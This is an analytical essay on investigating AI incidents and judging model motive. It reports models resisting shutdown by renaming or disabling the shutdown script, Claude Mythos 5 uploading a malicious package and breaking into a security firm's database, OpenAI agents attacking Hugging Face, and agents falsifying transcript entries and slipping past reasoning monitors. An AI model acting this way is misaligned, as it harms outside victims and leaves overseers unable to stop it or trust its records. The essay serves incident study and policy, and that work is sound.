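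In the other 93% of episodes, the model often just tried to submit early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. But in the second version, where the researchers had told it to comply, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete its task. In every failure to comply in the second version, the reasoning included a need to finish the problems or at least keep its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time with the clearest instructions, over 500 episodes.

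The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, and that the experiment was evidence of a risk of accidents rather than of misalignment. The fourth version supports this most strongly, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced deletion. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Perfect compliance in 1,000 episodes is also still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

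Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. One of the prompts gave allowing the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts and agreed that they worked less well than its own. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials and found that compliance depended on the wording and position of the instruction. Models obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come before the user's message.

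Palisade says it never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and it largely agrees with Google DeepMind that they were trying to finish the task. The two groups disagree more about how far clear instructions solve the problem. A reader commented on the Google DeepMind post that "ambiguity" was the wrong word, arguing that the model works out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal and complies only because it gives more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that the reasoning was specific to this task and not evidence of a general drive.

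The objection has some merit. In the second version, the model did not comply immediately in 16% of episodes, even though its instructions plainly said it must. The study is good evidence against a strong survival drive, but it does not show that a model will respect a limit that gets in the way of its task, which is the kind of limit OpenAI's agents broke.

### Re-running a real incident

Anthropic used the same technique on its own incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it believed all of this was a simulation.

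On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, largely because of what the models had said. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a false belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made more difference.

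Re-running a model can also show whether an action was typical. Another Claude model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic ran it again from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The method only works for incidents that investigators can reproduce. They need the model, the full message history and a copy of the files, and even then they can't restore the outside websites the model was using. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated the research model behind most of the attack, so Wijk's team could not run it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it removed the best way to test the team's explanation.

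A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog chose case studies in which the model never mentioned being in a test, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out that it had recognised one.

### The model's reasoning and its internal activity

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Human suspects leave no such record, and it is usually the best source of hypotheses about a model's motive. It is much less reliable for confirming those hypotheses, because models leave things out. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

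Anthropic's researchers tested the claim about a simulation by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The evidence was therefore recognisable, and the model had interpreted it during the task in the way that let it continue. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

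Biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning referred to a simulation.

The record of a model's actions can also be unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Stuxnet used the same trick with recorded sensor readings, though the researchers found only small trials of it among the agents. The team found no attempts to falsify reasoning, perhaps because the agents did not expect the scorer to read it. The usual advice to compare independent records therefore still applies.

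Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, tested three tools that do this. They collected unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts and measured whether each edit changed the model's behaviour. AI predictors then had to guess the results, and those with a tool did no better than those that had only read the transcript. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

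Most of the behaviours in that test were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may be more useful for investigating elaborate deception. For now, Karvonen and colleagues think claims about causes based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. Anthropic was similarly cautious about its own readings of Mythos 5, which it treated as weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

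Anthropic frequently uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, because no other method gives evidence about a model's internal states. Ideally, researchers would test a causal claim by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but this is often hard to do cleanly. An investigator could reasonably use the tools to decide what to test next, but should not base a verdict on them.

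### What does not carry over

There are no useful base rates yet for how often an alarming act by an AI is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, while Anthropic found misalignment in all three of the incidents it has studied in depth. Neither set is a representative sample, because the ten examples were chosen to make a point and the three incidents were serious enough to reach other people's computers.

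The two sources use the labels differently. The essay counts an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, among its benign cases because the model took overly aggressive actions out of eagerness to finish the user's task. Anthropic cites reckless actions by the same model as an earlier form of the misalignment in its incidents. Researchers would need to agree on how to label such cases before they could count them.

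Any rate would also go out of date quickly, whereas the base rate for cut telecom cables is more stable. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

A second difficulty is that a model may have no stable aim to discover. It can contain one process that drives an action and another that disapproves of it, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, yet one of them refused to take part. The police investigating Boden had to explain what one man wanted, but for a model it often makes more sense to ask how frequently it does something, and under what conditions. A motive in this sense is a short description that predicts the model's behaviour across many situations.

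The third problem is that the developer is both the main witness and an interested party. CrowdStrike was in this position too, but outsiders could examine a crashed computer. In the OpenAI case, the company held the agents' reasoning. It also chose the dates for the outside investigation, agreed the questions, and could redact non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators were to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from the last week. Either way, the investigation left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

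Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that the inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was too small and too narrow. One argued that it was not independent at all, because the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That goes too far, because the investigators stand by their conclusions, openly said that such considerations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, and contradicted OpenAI about the agents' main motive. OpenAI also invited them back twice to see more data. But the critics are right that the investigators could not check what OpenAI had placed out of scope. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* adds that the company's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, so readers can't easily judge the report's diagnosis.

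The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR, where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic is an improvement, though it still required Anthropic's consent. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks instead of six days, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

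### Does intent matter?

One could argue that establishing an agent's intent is not worth the effort. The victim of a break-in suffers the same harm whether the agent was confused or scheming, and mainly needs to know whether it will happen again. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew whose agents they were. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the test seemed poorly isolated and monitored, a judgment that did not depend on the agents' motives. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

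Developers can also estimate the chance of recurrence without determining the model's motive. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by conduct, on one scale for how far an agent overreached and another for how deceptive it was. This avoids some arguments about motive, but not all, because the first scale measures how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its limits.

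The strongest reason to establish motive is that the right fix depends on it. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a command that the filter misses. *Why did my model do that* also argues for finding out whether a model was scheming or confused before choosing a fix. In July, OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet within a day or so of the tests resuming, which supports this argument.

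In the first few days, responders should contain the harm before trying to explain it. Motive becomes important when the developer has to decide whether to run the model again, and with what safeguards.

### Reporting before the diagnosis

The law will often require a report before anyone knows what caused the incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 already requires a report within 15 days. Many of the incidents discussed here would fall outside both laws, but the deadlines give an idea of how much investigators can learn before a report is due.

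Of the ten cases with a known time to correction, three (CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and the FAA) would have met a 72-hour deadline. Two more (Hugging Face and Illinois) would have met a 15-day deadline. The other five corrections took between seven weeks and about three years.

Determining motive takes longer than identifying the models involved. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company publicly named its models two days later, within 72 hours. Fifteen days after the alarm, Wijk's team had made only the first of its three visits and had seen about 285 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it would use. It revised its report substantially after each of the next two visits. The findings were published 38 days after the alarm.

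A short deadline is still worth having if the first report can leave the cause open. If OpenAI had been required to report the administrator-level break-in it found on 5 July within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI would only have needed to report that test agents had taken control of an internal server.

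A hurried guess can become the official explanation, as it did at Oldsmar. Anthropic blames its mistaken account of 30 July partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Regulators could reduce this risk by accepting "cause unknown" in the first report and requiring a second one when the investigation ends. They can do less about incidents that a developer has not noticed. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.
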